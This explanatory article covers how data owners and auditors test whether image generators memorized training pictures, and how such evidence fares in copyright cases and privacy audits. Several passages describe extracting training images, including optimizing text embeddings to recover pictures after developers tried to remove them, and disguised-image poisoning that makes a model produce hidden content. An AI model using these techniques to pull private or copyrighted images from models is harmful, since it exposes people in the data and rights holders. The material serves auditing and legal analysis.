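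A more careful approach compares images from just before the cut-off with images from just after it. This can make the two groups look alike, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the test then covers only images from that short period. The images a model is most likely to memorize are usually older ones that have had time to spread across the web. The official cut-off may also be inexact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its training data can include later material. And if a developer scraped a site a year before the cut-off, the training set could include the site's whole older archive but none of its pictures from the last month before the cut-off.

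The remaining option is to compare a published work with versions that the owner kept private. A photographer might publish one frame from a burst of ten and keep the rest. But photographers tend to publish the best frame, so the published one is not a random pick.

Even a random pick would leave another problem, because publishing a work changes what other people put online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random from a list, and that a developer trained a language model on web pages after removing every excerpt from the books. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with the name "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

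A famous news photograph has the same effect, since people crop, repost, paint and parody it. Whether this makes a positive result false depends on what the owner is complaining about. The owner can reasonably count a repost as use of the picture because it is a copy, but a painting of the same scene is a different work. The effect is probably small for an obscure picture that nobody reposted or imitated.

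### Random markers

An owner can avoid these problems by adding the randomness on purpose. Before publishing, the owner draws one marker, or canary, at random from a set X of equally likely markers and hides it in the work. In a news article it could be a meaningless string in the page's code. Later, the owner scores the model on every marker in X and ranks them. If the owner claims use only when the real marker is among the top k,

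FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of markers in the set. With 1,000 markers and a cut-off at the top 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%.

If a model did not train on the marked work, the owner's draw of a marker had no influence on the model. At most ten of the 1,000 markers can be in the model's top ten, so the chance that the owner drew one of them is at most 10 in 1,000. This bound holds for every model that did not train on the work, so nobody has to train one. It holds even if a model ranks one marker far above the rest, because the owner would still have had to draw that marker.

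The bound holds only if the marker is drawn uniformly at random and is so meaningless that it doesn't influence anything else on the web. The owner also has to be able to prove which marker was drawn and which cut-off applied, for example by depositing a sealed record with a third party before publication. Otherwise the owner could look at the ranking first and then claim to have drawn the winning marker.

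A marker in a picture must also survive resizing and compression and leave a trace in the model. So far, most of the evidence for individual images comes from models that do not generate pictures. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) combines any black-box membership test with a statistical test whose false-detection rate the data owner can choose. The paper tests this method on image classifiers and foundation models. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (2025), by the same team, extends the idea to single images and tests it on classifiers, visual encoders and CLIP.

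The false positive rate should be calculated from the random draw, not from a formula that assumes how scores are distributed. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024), which proposes marking pictures with random colour stripes, tested an earlier marking method on image classifiers and found a false positive rate of 1.9%, even with the significance level set to one in a hundred million.

One marker may leave too weak a trace in a model that trained on the picture only once. An owner with many pictures can make two versions of each, with different faint markers, and toss a coin to decide which to publish. A model that didn't train on the published pictures should favour the published version about half the time, and the probability that it would do so for 65 or more of 100 pictures is 0.18%. If training makes a model favour the published version only 53% of the time, the owner needs about 2,500 pictures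 for a result three standard deviations above chance (75 more than the expected 1,250, with a standard deviation of 25).

### Watermarks across a collection

Zhang and colleagues also accept data watermarks, which spread one secret signal over a whole collection so that a model trained on it repeats the signal in its outputs. For text, a random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the watermarked text uses green ones more often. In their example, a passage has 28 green words where a human writer would use about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

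Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, developed a version for images. They split each picture X and one fixed canary image V into waves with the Fourier transform, then blend them:

marked picture = (1 − α·M) · X + α·M · V

M is 1 for the broadest waves and decreases towards fine detail, and α is 0.02, so at most 2% of any wave comes from the canary. Marking takes 0.39 seconds per picture. The owner trains a small classifier on pairs of original and marked pictures, then runs it on pictures generated by the suspect model.

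Ho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 on marked and unmarked Pokémon drawings. Using 30 generated pictures per model, SpectralCanary identified which models had trained on marked drawings with 94.8% accuracy on average. The best rival, *EnTruth* (2024), reached 86.4%. EnTruth plants template images instead and alters only 0.5% of the data, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when Ho and colleagues rewrote the captions before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5. SpectralCanary's lowest accuracy was 58.5%, after random alterations to the training images. Replacing the marked waves removed the signal but greatly reduced image quality.

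These results don't yet amount to proof in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. Ho and colleagues get their false positive rate from models that they trained on the unmarked drawings, which an outsider cannot do for a commercial model. Their statistical test checks whether the suspect's scores are higher than those of reference models. A model that was not trained on the marked drawings could also score higher because of some other small difference, such as a tendency towards darker pictures, and generating more pictures would make that difference more statistically significant. Ho and colleagues warn against treating a positive result as standalone proof. They also did not test a marked collection mixed into a much larger unmarked one, as happens when a photo agency's pictures end up in pre-training data.

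Drawing the canary image at random would fix the first problem. The owner could pick one of 1,000 candidate images at random, train a classifier for each candidate, and check where the chosen image ranks on the suspect's outputs. This would take more computation, but the k/|X| bound would apply.

Ranking would also protect against keys that happen to produce too many false positives. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) measured false positive rates for watermarks that identify AI output, using 1,000 keys for each method. With a target rate of 1% on computer code, the green-and-red-word method averaged 1.13%, but 23.8% of the keys exceeded 1.5%.

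### Reproducing the image

Extraction is the only one of the accepted routes that works for images the owner has already published without a marker. If a model outputs a near copy, the owner can argue that this would almost never happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues express the argument as

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

where P is the set of prompts that the owner tries and U is the set of plausible outputs. They assume that all outputs in U are about equally likely, and they concede that nobody can measure the size of U exactly. A model that answers "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has revealed nothing about its training data, because there is hardly any other plausible answer.

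With an image model, each new starting noise is another attempt at reproducing a picture. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* searched 175 million pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. An owner who found one particular photograph among that many would need U to contain at least 17.5 billion pictures to claim a false positive rate of 1%. About 34 independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely either way, produce that many combinations, and a street photograph has far more such details in its faces, shadows, signs and cropping.

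A simple logo in a model's output may be weaker evidence that the model was trained on a particular image, especially if the prompt contains the company's name. The model may have learned the logo from thousands of photographs of shop signs and shirts. A perfect copy therefore shows that the logo appeared somewhere in the training data, but not that the developer used the company's own file. Product photos on white backgrounds raise a similar problem, because two photographers can take nearly the same picture of the same bottle.

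If a model generates a near copy of a widely copied photograph, that is strong evidence that it trained on the photograph in some form, because there are too many plausible alternatives for chance to be a likely explanation. It is weak evidence of which copy the developer used, such as the owner's licensed file, a poster or a repost. The training set may not even contain a visible copy. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), a model trained on 1,000 ordinary faces and 100 disguised images, built to stand in for pictures with a red letter "A". Three of 20 generated pictures showed the letter, although the pictures with the visible letter were not in the training set.

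The prompt must not describe the image too closely. A text embedding optimized to reproduce a picture comes from an enormous set of possible inputs, which makes P enormous and the bound useless. The most convincing extraction uses a short, ordinary prompt that the owner chose in advance.

### Testing a whole collection

Most owners who go to court have many pictures, and weak evidence from each can add up. Dataset inference combines it into one verdict. CDI is the version for diffusion models. CISPA (2025), a German research centre that helped develop it, announced that CDI "can prove whether specific images were employed in a model's training". The technique works like this:

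1. The owner gives a neutral arbitrator a set of published pictures and an equally large set of unpublished ones from the same source.
2. The arbitrator computes several membership scores for each picture, including the denoising error at ten timesteps, SecMI and PIA. One new score destroys the parts of the noisy latent that affect the error most and measures how well the network restores them.
3. A simple classifier (logistic regression) learns on four fifths of the pictures to combine these scores, then rates the remaining fifth. The arbitrator repeats this until every picture has a rating.
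4. A t-test checks whether the published pictures have a higher average rating. A p-value below 0.01 counts as evidence that the developer used the collection.

The individual scores barely worked on the eight models that Dubiński and colleagues tested. At a false positive rate of 1%, the loss threshold found 1.6% of members on average and PIA found 2.2%. Combining pictures helped a lot, as the table shows for four of the models. Passes are training steps times batch size, divided by the number of training images.

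| Model | Training images | Passes | Pictures needed for p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, 256 pixels | 1.2 million | 178 | 6,000 |
| DiT, 512 pixels | 1.2 million | 85 | 1,000 |
| U-ViT, text-to-image | 83,000 | 3,084 | 200 |
| U-ViT, text-to-image, deeper | 83,000 | 3,084 | 70 |

The figure of 70 pictures in the CDI paper's abstract comes from a small model that trained on each image about 3,000 times. Testing a large text-to-image model that trained on each picture about once would probably require far more. CDI also needs at least gray-box access, which rules out most commercial services. It tolerates mistakes in the owner's list, and for some models it still worked when the developer had trained on fewer than half of the listed pictures.

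To check for false alarms, Dubiński and colleagues ran CDI on two sets of non-members and got average p-values between 0.38 and 0.40. These averages don't show how often the p-value falls below 0.01, which is the rate that matters to an accused developer. If the p-value were near zero in a tenth of the runs and evenly spread between 0 and 1 in the rest, the average would still be 0.45. Both sets also came from the same held-out data, so they matched by construction. CDI is sound only if the sets match, an assumption that *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) makes explicit for a related method. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the unpublished set could consist of sketches for the published works, but sketches and finished works are different kinds of picture.

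### Why small differences matter

Suppose a per-image test has an AUC of 0.53, about what the older tests achieve on properly matched LAION images. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, their centres are 0.106 standard deviations apart. The difference between two averages of n images each has a standard error of √(2/n), so it reaches three standard errors when

n = 2 · (3 / 0.106)² ≈ 1,600

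With 1,600 published and 1,600 unpublished pictures, a per-image test that barely beats guessing can give a result that would occur by chance about once in 740 tries. A test with an AUC of 0.60 needs 140 pictures per group to reach that level, and one with an AUC of 0.51 needs about 14,000.

This calculation can't distinguish membership from other causes of a difference in scores. If the unpublished pictures are just slightly harder to denoise, enough to shift their scores by the same 0.106 standard deviations, the result would be the same even if the developer never trained on the published ones. Larger collections make this problem worse because they make smaller differences detectable. With 10,000 pictures per group, the test can detect an AUC of 0.512.

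Checking beforehand that the two groups look alike offers limited protection. Qi and colleagues considered their benchmark nearly unbiased because a classifier told the groups apart with only 53.3% accuracy. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if a membership score picked up all of that difference, about 660 pictures per group would produce a three-sigma result even if the model had trained on none of them.

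Dataset inference can wrongly indicate that a model was trained on particular data, as an experiment with text showed. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly split a single blogger's posts into training, non-member and held-out sets. They fine-tuned a language model on the training set, then used dataset inference to test whether it had trained on the non-members. The test wrongly indicated that it had (p = 0.002), even though a classifier that never saw the model could hardly tell the non-members from the held-out posts (AUC 0.52). The researchers note that a dishonest data owner could exploit this by choosing an unsuitable held-out set.

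This is probably partly because they cut several passages from each post, and the t-test counts them as independent evidence even though passages from one post are similar. Photographs from one shoot also resemble one another, so if a photographer submits 2,000 pictures from 20 shoots, the collection may contain closer to 20 independent pieces of evidence than 2,000.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference and two other methods on 25 language models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. With a properly matched reference set, dataset inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right and produced no false positives. Without one, it wrongly counted differences between datasets as evidence of training. They conclude that records of a developer's training data are still more reliable than any of these tests.

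### Replacing the unpublished set

Some researchers generate the missing comparison set instead. Zhao and colleagues train a language model to write continuations in the owner's style, then train two classifiers to separate real passages from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. The second should do better only if the suspect model was trained on the real passages. Comparing the two classifiers controls for differences visible in the text, but the method needs a good generator. With 2,000 documents per dataset, Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method was right in 12 of 32 cases.

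For images, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate what share of a collection the developer used. They rework each picture with an image generator from a different family than the suspect model, because a diffusion model would find another diffusion model's output unusually easy to denoise. They treat the results as non-members. They also pass the original pictures through the generator's autoencoder, so that both groups have the same artefacts. The scores of the originals should then be a mixture:

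scores of the collection = π · scores of members + (1 − π) · scores of non-members

An estimator finds the best-fitting π. For 1,000 images, the whole procedure takes about 43 minutes on one A100 GPU, while training a single shadow model for the same target would take 1,500 hours.

On four autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, the average error in the estimated share π was between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on the model and estimator. On the only diffusion model, it was between 0.22 and 0.28. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 0.25 if the true shares were evenly spaced from 10% to 100%. The autoencoder step, meant to remove a bias, worsened the diffusion model's estimates with all four estimators. With real held-out pictures instead of generated ones, the error was below 0.1, so the generated comparison set seems to be the weak point.

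Łapacz and colleagues also do not cover the case where a developer used none of the pictures. For that case they point to dataset inference, which needs the held-out set they wanted to avoid. A court would have to decide whether the developer used any of the pictures before asking what share was used.

### Deciding at random what to publish

Neither CDI nor the usage estimate currently answers the objection by Zhang and colleagues. Both lack models trained without the disputed pictures, and instead use comparison pictures that may differ from the disputed ones. CDI could answer most of the objection if the owner chose at random which pictures to publish. A photo agency with 4,000 new pictures could publish about half and keep the rest private, tossing one coin per shoot rather than per picture. A model trained on none of them would then be equally likely to show stronger signs of training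 on either half, apart from the effect that publication has on other people's pictures. The agency should compare the result with those from other random divisions of the shoots.

Withholding half of a catalogue is expensive, so publishing one of two marked versions of each picture is probably more practical. Neither design helps with pictures that are already online, but their owner can try to extract copies from the model or ask a court to order the developer to disclose the training data.

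## Using memorization evidence in copyright cases

A copyright owner can argue that an image model's developer copied a picture during training, that the model's weights contain a copy of it, or that the model outputs a copy. Courts treat these as separate claims, and evidence for one may not help prove another.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copied the picture during training | The training data, download records, admissions, a random marker | A low denoising error on one picture |
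| The weights contain a copy | An ordinary prompt that returns the picture, and how often it does | Proof that the picture was in the training set |
| An output is a copy | The output next to the original, with the prompt that produced it | Any membership score |

### Copying during training

Training involves copying whether or not the model memorizes anything. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for scraping millions of its photographs. According to the English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Stability stored every training image on Amazon's cloud servers and loaded temporary copies into its graphics processors.

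The evidence that Stability had used Getty's photographs came largely from records and admissions. Stability accepted that the English part of LAION listed about 12.3 million Getty items and that at least some of Getty's copyright works had been used in training. Stable Diffusion also sometimes produced distorted Getty watermarks, from which the judge, Joanna Smith, inferred that its training data must have included watermarked pictures. Like the signals that researchers plant across a collection, the watermarks were evidence that Getty's pictures had been used, but they could not identify any single photograph.

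Getty dropped its training claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. A membership test could not have helped, because a picture's denoising error does not depend on where the model was trained.

A membership test cannot show who owns the copyright in a picture. Getty failed to prove that it owned two sample photographs because it could not show which company in its group had employed the photographer.

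The judge declined to estimate how many Getty photographs Stability had used. She pointed out that the model had not necessarily trained on every picture in the original dataset, because Stability had filtered the data for some versions. An owner who finds a picture in LAION should therefore also check whether it would have passed the filters for the version in question.

In the US, the dispute is usually about whether the copying was lawful. Defendants concede that their training data contains copies and argue fair use, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Fair use permits some unlicensed copying, depending largely on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025, judges accepted this defence for language models in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. Another judge rejected it for Ross Intelligence, which had used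 a competitor's legal summaries to build its own research service. An appeals court upheld the finding against Ross in September 2026 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026).

Membership evidence matters more when the developer disputes which works it used, or how many. Evox Productions, a car photography company, accuses Stability, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. The case was still at the motions stage in October 2026. Searching the training data, if it is public, can count the photographs far more reliably than any test of the model. If the data is secret, testing the model on the whole collection might support a request for disclosure, but such tests are too statistically limited to be a good substitute for the data.

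### Getty's argument about the weights

With the training claim gone, Getty relied on a UK law that forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work for business if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An infringing copy can be an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability could not have made the weights without copying Getty's photographs, so anyone who downloaded the weights in the UK was importing an infringing copy.

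Getty argued that the way Stability had made the weights was enough to establish infringement. It did not argue that the weights were a copy of its photographs or stored copies of them.

The judge agreed with Getty on one preliminary point, that an "article" need not be a physical object. The statute covers storage in any medium, which she read as including cloud storage, although that did not exist when Parliament passed the statute in 1988. Downloading the weights would therefore count as importing them, and UK users may have downloaded them millions of times. Using Stability's hosted service would not count, because the servers were abroad and the user never received the model.

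Getty lost because the judge held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it contained a copy at some point. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's photographs, but in her view they had never contained a copy of the photographs.

Her account of the weights drew on evidence from Thomas Brox, an expert witness, who compared the 220 terabytes of images in LAION-5B with the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they cannot store all the images.

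Stable Diffusion's weights average about 21 bytes for each of its 160 million training images, but this average does not rule out copies of a few images. The 109 images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from version 1.4 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* would take up only about 11 megabytes at 100 kilobytes each, or 0.3% of the weight file. A network can use a small part of its capacity for a few pictures and the rest for general patterns.

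The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can output images nearly identical to training images. The technical primer, which both sides had approved, stated that a network can generalize and memorize at the same time. The judge recorded this evidence but found nothing to show that the model had memorized any of Getty's works.

Farmaki, a legal academic, also reads the ruling to mean that some models memorize works, but Getty could not assert that these weights contained one of its own. The legal blog TechnoLlama agrees with the judge and describes memorization as critics' main objection. The critics are right about the technology, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 does reproduce some training images from their captions. But their objection is weaker as a criticism of the ruling, because Getty never argued memorization. A photographer whose picture is among the 109 could bring evidence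 that Getty did not offer.

### The appeal

In December 2025, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called the question novel and important, and said reasonable lawyers might disagree on it. She also required the order to state that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that Getty's parallel US case was continuing at that time.

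The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026 and had not published a ruling by early December. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a key question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy itself.

The outcome of the appeal will affect which tests are useful in the UK. If Getty wins, a copyright owner would not need to show that a model memorized anything. Proof that the developer copied the picture to make the model could be enough, even if the training took place abroad, so membership evidence would become more valuable. If Stability wins, an owner who objects to the weights will have to show that they contain a copy, which requires a trigger or an extracted picture. The appeal is unlikely to settle how strong that evidence must be, because Getty did not claim that the model had stored its photographs.

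### GEMA v OpenAI: memorized song lyrics

A German court reached the opposite result a week after the Getty judgment, in a case about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the model contained reproductions of the lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them, pay damages and disclose how much it had earned from them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

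GEMA asked ChatGPT for the chorus or a verse of each song and compared the answers with the lyrics. The court accepted a close match as proof of memorization, although it did not know exactly what data OpenAI had trained on. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, if a text was in the training data and the model reproduces it in response to a query, the court treats this as initial evidence that the model stores a copy. How the storage works does not matter, and the copy need not be exact.

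OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together probable words and does not always give the same answer. The court rejected this argument because users could still obtain the lyrics. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers collecting and converting the training data but not memorizing works during training.

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that an appeal against the ruling is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a music generator. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the case concerned six songs, including "Mambo No. 5", and that this ruling can also be appealed.

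The Munich and London courts disagree less than the outcomes suggest, because GEMA showed that the model reproduced particular works, while Getty accepted that the weights held none of its own. A photographer with evidence like GEMA's would enter a photograph's caption, obtain a near copy and ask the court to infer that the weights contain the photograph.

A close match to a detailed street scene would be about as strong evidence of memorization as a close match to a verse, because both are very unlikely to arise by chance. A close match to a plain product shot would be much weaker evidence.

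### The weights in US law

When Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, US courts had not decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. The closest case on images is Andersen v. Stability AI, in which a group of artists sued Stability and other companies. In 2023 the judge dismissed their claim that training the model on their art was enough to make it an infringing derivative work (an adaptation of existing works). The artists revised their complaint, and in August 2024 the judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed. He held that works stored as mathematical representations could support a claim at that stage, and left for later whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' works.

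The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded in a pre-publication report of May 2025, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, that a model's weights may infringe if the model has retained or memorized a substantial part of a work's protected expression. Courts do not have to follow this view. If they adopt it, an artist will need evidence about particular works, not just a general finding that the model memorizes some images.

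The report also suggests that a developer has a stronger fair use defence if it effectively prevents its model from outputting protected material. Extraction tests could therefore matter even when the developer admits copying the works, because they measure how well its safeguards work.

### Is the picture straightforward to extract?

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They write about language models, whose weights store statistical relationships and whose outputs vary from one attempt to the next. They say this approach is unsatisfying as policy but is the one courts are most likely to adopt under current law.

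Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the cases discussed, including Andersen, Kadrey and Bartz, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The test helps defendants whose models reproduce works only when someone makes a great effort to extract them. It would probably have gone against OpenAI in Munich, where simple questions were enough to get the works out of the model.

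Diffusion models offer many intermediate cases, because researchers have measured how often a prompt produces a copy and how much effort it takes to find such a prompt. If a caption produces a copy in 2% of pictures, the lowest rate that Carlini and colleagues counted in their search, someone who generates 50 pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one copy. Most people would call getting a copy this way straightforward. If the rate were one in a million, a copyright owner could hardly call it straightforward, even though a copy would eventually appear.

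The table shows how the test might apply to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and modified versions of it. The last column is an inference from Lemley and Cooper's argument, which does not cover these cases.

| What produces the copy | What the user needs | Straightforward? |
|---|---|---|
| The original caption, in at least 2% of outputs | A prompt and some patience | Yes |
| The original caption, after undoing a change to the text padding | The weights and a small change to the code | Probably |
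| An embedding found in about 50 optimization steps | The weights, some programming skill and the picture itself | Unclear |
| An embedding found in 500 steps or more | The same, and more computing time | No, since this also works for pictures outside the training set |

### Pictures that only an optimized embedding reproduces

Some pictures fall in the unclear row because a developer has tried to remove them from the model. Pruning can stop the original caption from producing a copy, but DoRI, which optimizes a text embedding, often recovers the picture within 50 steps.

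The search could be considered straightforward partly because it takes little computing power. Fifty steps with a batch of eight need about 400 passes through the network, plus the extra work of computing gradients, while Carlini and colleagues used 8,000 passes on each caption they tried. Anyone with the weights could run the search on a single graphics card.

The main reason not to count a picture recovered by inversion is that the search requires that picture as its target. Only someone who already has the picture can run the search, and they gain nothing by extracting it. Carlini and colleagues exclude such searches from their definition of extraction for a similar reason.

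This objection weakens once someone publishes the embedding, because anyone with the weights could then load it and generate the picture without having seen the original. The published file would work like a password to a locked archive, which contains a copy of its contents even while locked.

The password analogy is flawed because a password is much shorter than what it unlocks, whereas a text embedding is large enough to describe the whole picture. The copy could therefore be in the embedding rather than in the weights. A ten-word caption is too short to hold that much information, so if it reproduces a detailed picture, the detail must come mostly from the weights.

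A court could reasonably accept an optimized embedding as evidence that the weights retain the picture, provided that finding the embedding took far fewer steps than it does for comparable pictures the model never trained on. Whether the picture is also straightforward to extract would remain a legal judgment. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, it probably would not be if ordinary prompts don't reproduce it.

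If a model counted as a copy only when a prompt could retrieve the picture, developers would have an odd incentive to break the link between the caption and the picture while leaving the picture recoverable. The rule makes some sense for a hosted service, whose users can enter only prompts, but much less for an open model, where anyone can supply an embedding or reverse the change. Courts may treat the same weights differently depending on how the developer releases them.

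Developers can also use these tests to defend themselves. When Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network to forget its memorized pictures, DoRI recovered only 2% of them. If a search shown to work on the original model failed to recover a disputed picture from the fine-tuned one, that would support a developer's claim to have removed it.

### Disagreement over the functional test

People who think the test is too narrow can argue that if a short prompt reproduces a detailed photograph even once, the photograph's details must already have been in the weights. A low success rate would make the copy harder to extract, but it would still be there. The Munich court's reasoning is close to this view, although the court did not have to consider a work that was hard to extract.

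*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that researchers and courts have not clearly distinguished memorization in generative models from copying in copyright law. Many memorization studies use extraction attacks or carefully chosen prompts to test what a model can reproduce, not whether anyone has infringed a copyright.

Image researchers may call a picture memorized if its SSCD similarity to an output is above 0.7, but no court has adopted that threshold as a legal test. Copyright protects original expression, and two images can score high because they share a subject, or low even though one copies a distinctive part of the other. Memorization results are still useful evidence of what a model can do and how easily, as long as the court applies its own test of copying.

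### Judging an output

When a copyright owner complains about an output, its content matters more than how the model produced it. A court compares the output with the original and asks whether it reproduces a substantial part of the original's protected expression. Exact copies are the easiest case. When the model has memorized a template, it may reproduce a room from a furniture advertisement with a different carpet, and the owner has to show that the repeated part is original enough to protect.

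Getty had also claimed that Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its photographs, but dropped this claim after Stability blocked the prompts Getty had cited as examples. Getty accepted that the block largely gave it what it wanted. Blocking prompts works on a hosted service but doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded. Other prompts may produce the same picture, since searches have found prompts that trigger memorized images without matching the original captions.

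Getty's trade mark claim did reach judgment, but it succeeded only in part. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She found that some pictures generated by version 1 of Stable Diffusion, used through Stability's own services, infringed Getty's iStock mark, and that pictures from version 2 infringed the Getty Images mark. Each finding rested on specific examples, such as a picture of a Japanese temple garden with a Getty watermark.

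The trademark infringement findings in Getty Images v Stability AI were limited partly because nobody could tell how often UK users had generated images with Getty or iStock watermarks. Getty had produced some of its examples with prompts such as "news photo of MTV VMAs", but it had no evidence of how often real users type "news photo". For Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, there was no evidence that any UK user had generated such a watermark.

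Most memorization studies measure how often a given prompt produces a copy, but not how often people use that prompt. Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring use by screening 13 million prompts from real users for likely triggers. A record of how often such prompts occur and what they produce would help a court judge the scale of the problem, though only the service's operator is likely to have one.

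The wording of the prompt can also affect who is responsible. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because GEMA had used simple prompts, but it accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing output. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That opinion concerns news articles and does not bind the court.

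An image owner gathering evidence should begin with short prompts that an ordinary user might type, and record every attempt, including those that didn't reproduce the image. With an open model, the owner should also save the model version, the starting noise and the sampler settings. If the sampler is deterministic, the developer's expert can then generate the same picture, so the two sides only have to argue about what it means in law.

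## Using these tests in privacy audits and checks on disclosed training data

A developer's internal auditor uses these tests to learn what an outsider could find out about the people in the data. The auditor already has the list of training images, so they don't need a test to check whether a picture is on it.

The auditor can also measure error rates that outsiders can only guess at. If the developer withholds from training 50,000 randomly chosen images out of a set of 160 million, it loses 0.03% of its data and has non-members from the same source as the members. A test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 50 of these non-members, enough to measure that rate reasonably well.

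### Choosing the harm

A model can expose people in several ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Harm | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing that someone's image was in the data | A model trained only on cancer patients | Membership tests on the most exposed patients |
| Reproducing a face or scan | Synthetic scans that a hospital shares with researchers | The share of outputs that copy a real scan, and what triggers them |
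| Linking a person to the data through other photos | A face model trained on a private archive | Identity tests with photos that the model did not train on |

Membership matters most when the training set is narrow. Learning that a medical image was in a set of scans from cancer patients reveals a diagnosis, while learning that a photo was among billions of web images reveals almost nothing. The harm also depends on how much the person running the test already knows. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns models of health records, argues that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk. Someone who needs the complete record to run the test already knows most of what it contains. An auditor of an image model should therefore repeat the test with a cropped picture, a small thumbnail or a different scan of the same person.

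### Planting canaries and running extraction

The auditor can plant canaries, choosing at random which ones enter the training set. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 pictures of invented people and puts 500 of them in. After training, a membership test flags 100 of the 500 that went in and 5 of the 500 that stayed out. The TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%. A difference in source can't explain the gap, because the pictures were assigned to the two groups at random.

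Ordinary-looking canaries would understate the danger, because unusual images and heavily repeated ones are the easiest to extract. Some canaries should therefore look odd, and some should appear ten or a hundred times in the training data. Using invented faces also keeps the audit from exposing a real person.

Canaries also show how much an extraction search misses. Suppose heavy sampling from the canaries' own captions shows that the model reproduces 100 of them, and a search of the whole model that uses less compute finds only 30 of them. The search probably misses many real training images as well, so the auditor should not report its count as the total.

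The auditor has to repeat all this after every fine-tuning run, with fresh canaries in the new data, because images added by fine-tuning are much easier to detect. If the developer releases the model's versions from before and after fine-tuning, outsiders can compare them. Joseph and Hoshen found nearly all the added COCO photographs this way.

### Scoring the most exposed people

Because an average can hide the patients at greatest risk, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured each patient's risk separately. They studied diagnostic classifiers, which label a scan or record, rather than image generators. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 models on random subsets of patients. They calculated an AUC for each record by comparing the confidence of models that had trained on it with the confidence of models that had not. A patient's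 score is the highest AUC among their records, since confirming one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

The attack did little better than guessing across all records combined, but it was almost always right for a small group of patients. Taking each patient's highest AUC favours patients with many records, but chance cannot explain AUCs near 1. With 100 models on each side, the AUC of a record that reveals nothing varies by about 0.04 around 0.5, so the best of ten such records would average about 0.56.

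On a set of skin photographs, larger networks diagnosed better but exposed more patients. No patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more in the smallest network. About one patient in 1,000 did in a vision transformer using 64 by 64 pixel images, and one in ten did when the same network used 128 by 128 pixel images.

The most exposed records also came disproportionately from certain groups. In a set of emergency department records, Medicaid patients appeared among the most exposed 1% more than twice as often as in the whole dataset, and Black patients 31% more often. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. An auditor who reports one AUC for everyone would miss these differences between groups.

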